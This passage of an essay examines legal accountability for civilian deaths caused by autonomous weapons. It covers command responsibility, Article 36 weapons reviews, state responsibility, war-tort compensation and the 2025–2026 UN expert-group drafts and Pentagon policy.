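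The choice of design affects who can be held responsible mainly through the evidence it leaves. If the responsibility advisor had displayed the trial results and the major had accepted them, prosecutors could prove what he knew. If it had displayed only the obligation to attack launchers, the record of that would help to clear him. It would be very difficult to convict the sergeant of a war crime, because her only belief about the lorry came from the machine and she had no time to form another.

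This gap in criminal law is older than autonomous weapons. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital killed 42 people, military investigators concluded that the aircraft's human crew did not know the target was a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges. Armies can prosecute carelessness under their own law, as the US Army did after the shooting in Somalia, but a court-martial would still have to identify a person whose carelessness caused the deaths.

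Under command responsibility, as set out in the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known that they were committing or about to commit them, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This covers a commander who ignores warning signs that an operator will deliberately aim an autonomous weapon at civilians. It does not cover the lorry case, because no subordinate committed a crime and a machine cannot commit one.

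Some lawyers would extend the doctrine by treating the weapon like a subordinate. A commander who heard that an aircraft had attacked a lorry carrying pipes would then have to ground it or face punishment for the next attack. That seems fair because the commander now knows about the danger. Punishing him for the first attack as well would be the injustice that Sparrow describes.

### Weapons reviews

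Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, and these reviews can assign responsibility before anyone dies. In the example, reviewers who obtained the trial results could have insisted on a warning in the manual or barred the aircraft from farming districts. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

The three designs call for different reviews. For built-in restraint, reviewers have to examine the behaviours and the function that combines them. A governor receives new rules of engagement for each mission, so a single review cannot approve every rule in advance, but it can approve the procedure for writing and checking them. For a supervised weapon, reviewers should assess the operator's screen, time to decide and workload, including how many aircraft the operator watches at once, as well as the aircraft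 itself.

Weapons reviews provide limited accountability because Article 36 does not require states to publish them. A victim's family may never find out whether a review took place. A state that skips a review breaks the treaty, but no individual commits a war crime merely by approving a weapon after a careless review.

In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected to draft UN wording under which states "should" carry out reviews and other safeguards "in addition to their legal obligations". It pointed out that reviews are already a legal obligation for many states, and argued that preventing harm throughout a weapon's life should be given no less weight than the draft's other provisions.

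### State responsibility and war torts

A state is responsible for an unlawful killing by its armed forces whether or not any individual is found guilty. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. This applies equally whether the weapon is restrained by constrained behaviours, a governor or a supervisor, because in each case the state's forces chose to use it.

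The families would still have to show that there was a violation, and a reasonable mistake made after all feasible precautions may not be one. They could argue that passing on the trial results was a feasible precaution, but the state and its supplier hold the evidence they would need. They would also need somewhere to bring the claim. Foreign courts generally grant states immunity for what their armed forces do in war, and the International Court of Justice upheld this in 2012 even for Nazi Germany's crimes in Italy. In practice, compensation usually depends on the state's willingness to pay.

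In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a remedy she called war torts. A tort is a wrong for which the law requires compensation rather than punishment. She argued that an autonomous weapon could seriously violate the laws of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that the state using it should then have to pay. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

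Making states liable for all civilian harm is more practical than making them liable only for harm by autonomous weapons. Under the narrower rule, the families of the farm workers would have to prove that no person had approved the attack, which they could not tell from the ground. A state could also avoid paying by having an operator press a button. Under the broader rule, neither the families nor the state would have any reason to argue about how autonomous the weapon was.

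War torts could also encourage safer design, but only if the payments were large enough. Suppose that fixing the recognition software would cost $2 million and prevent ten deaths. After Kunduz, the United States reportedly paid $6,000 for each person killed. At that rate, the fix would save the state only $60,000 in compensation. The settlement over the Iranian airliner provided $300,000 for each wage-earning victim. At that rate, the fix would save $3 million, so even a state that cared only about money would fix the software.

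The main objection is that a rich state might treat compensation as a fee for killing civilians. War torts should therefore supplement criminal law, not replace it. Getting states to agree to the scheme is a harder problem, because those that fight most often would expect to pay the most.

### The UN drafts and recent military policy

In its December 2025 draft, which later versions replaced, the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (CCW GGE on LAWS) stated that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States would have to ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of human command, and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that might involve violations. The draft used "must" for the duty to investigate but only recommended understandable interfaces, guidance and training, using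 "should".

The draft would help explain failures, but it would leave each state to investigate itself. It also recommended preventing a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters, including through machine learning during use, without human intervention. That would exclude many of the cases that most worried Matthias. The section on accountability did not mention compensation for victims.

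A July 2026 draft of the group's final report went further on evidence by setting requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC (2026). Traceability would matter most for a weapon with built-in restraint, which might otherwise leave no record of why it fired.

Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the statement about machines but insisted that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This is largely true of blame, because it is unfair to punish people for what they could not control, but even without such control a state can pay compensation for a death that nobody could have prevented.

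Governments disagree about whether the law needs to change. In a March 2026 Reuters interview carried by ThePrint, the chair of the expert group said some states want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps. The United States and Russia argue that existing law is sufficient. They have a point about the state's responsibility, which does not depend on how a weapon selects its targets. But existing law gives much less help to families who need evidence and a court that will hear them.

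The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes sharp divisions over binding requirements for human judgement and control. The 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, but it does not create a right to compensation. In January 2026 a Pentagon memo on AI strategy instructed officials to include permission for any lawful use in contracts for AI services. A company that cannot restrict how the military uses its software has a stronger argument that the military should answer for the results, but it should still have to disclose the errors it found in testing.
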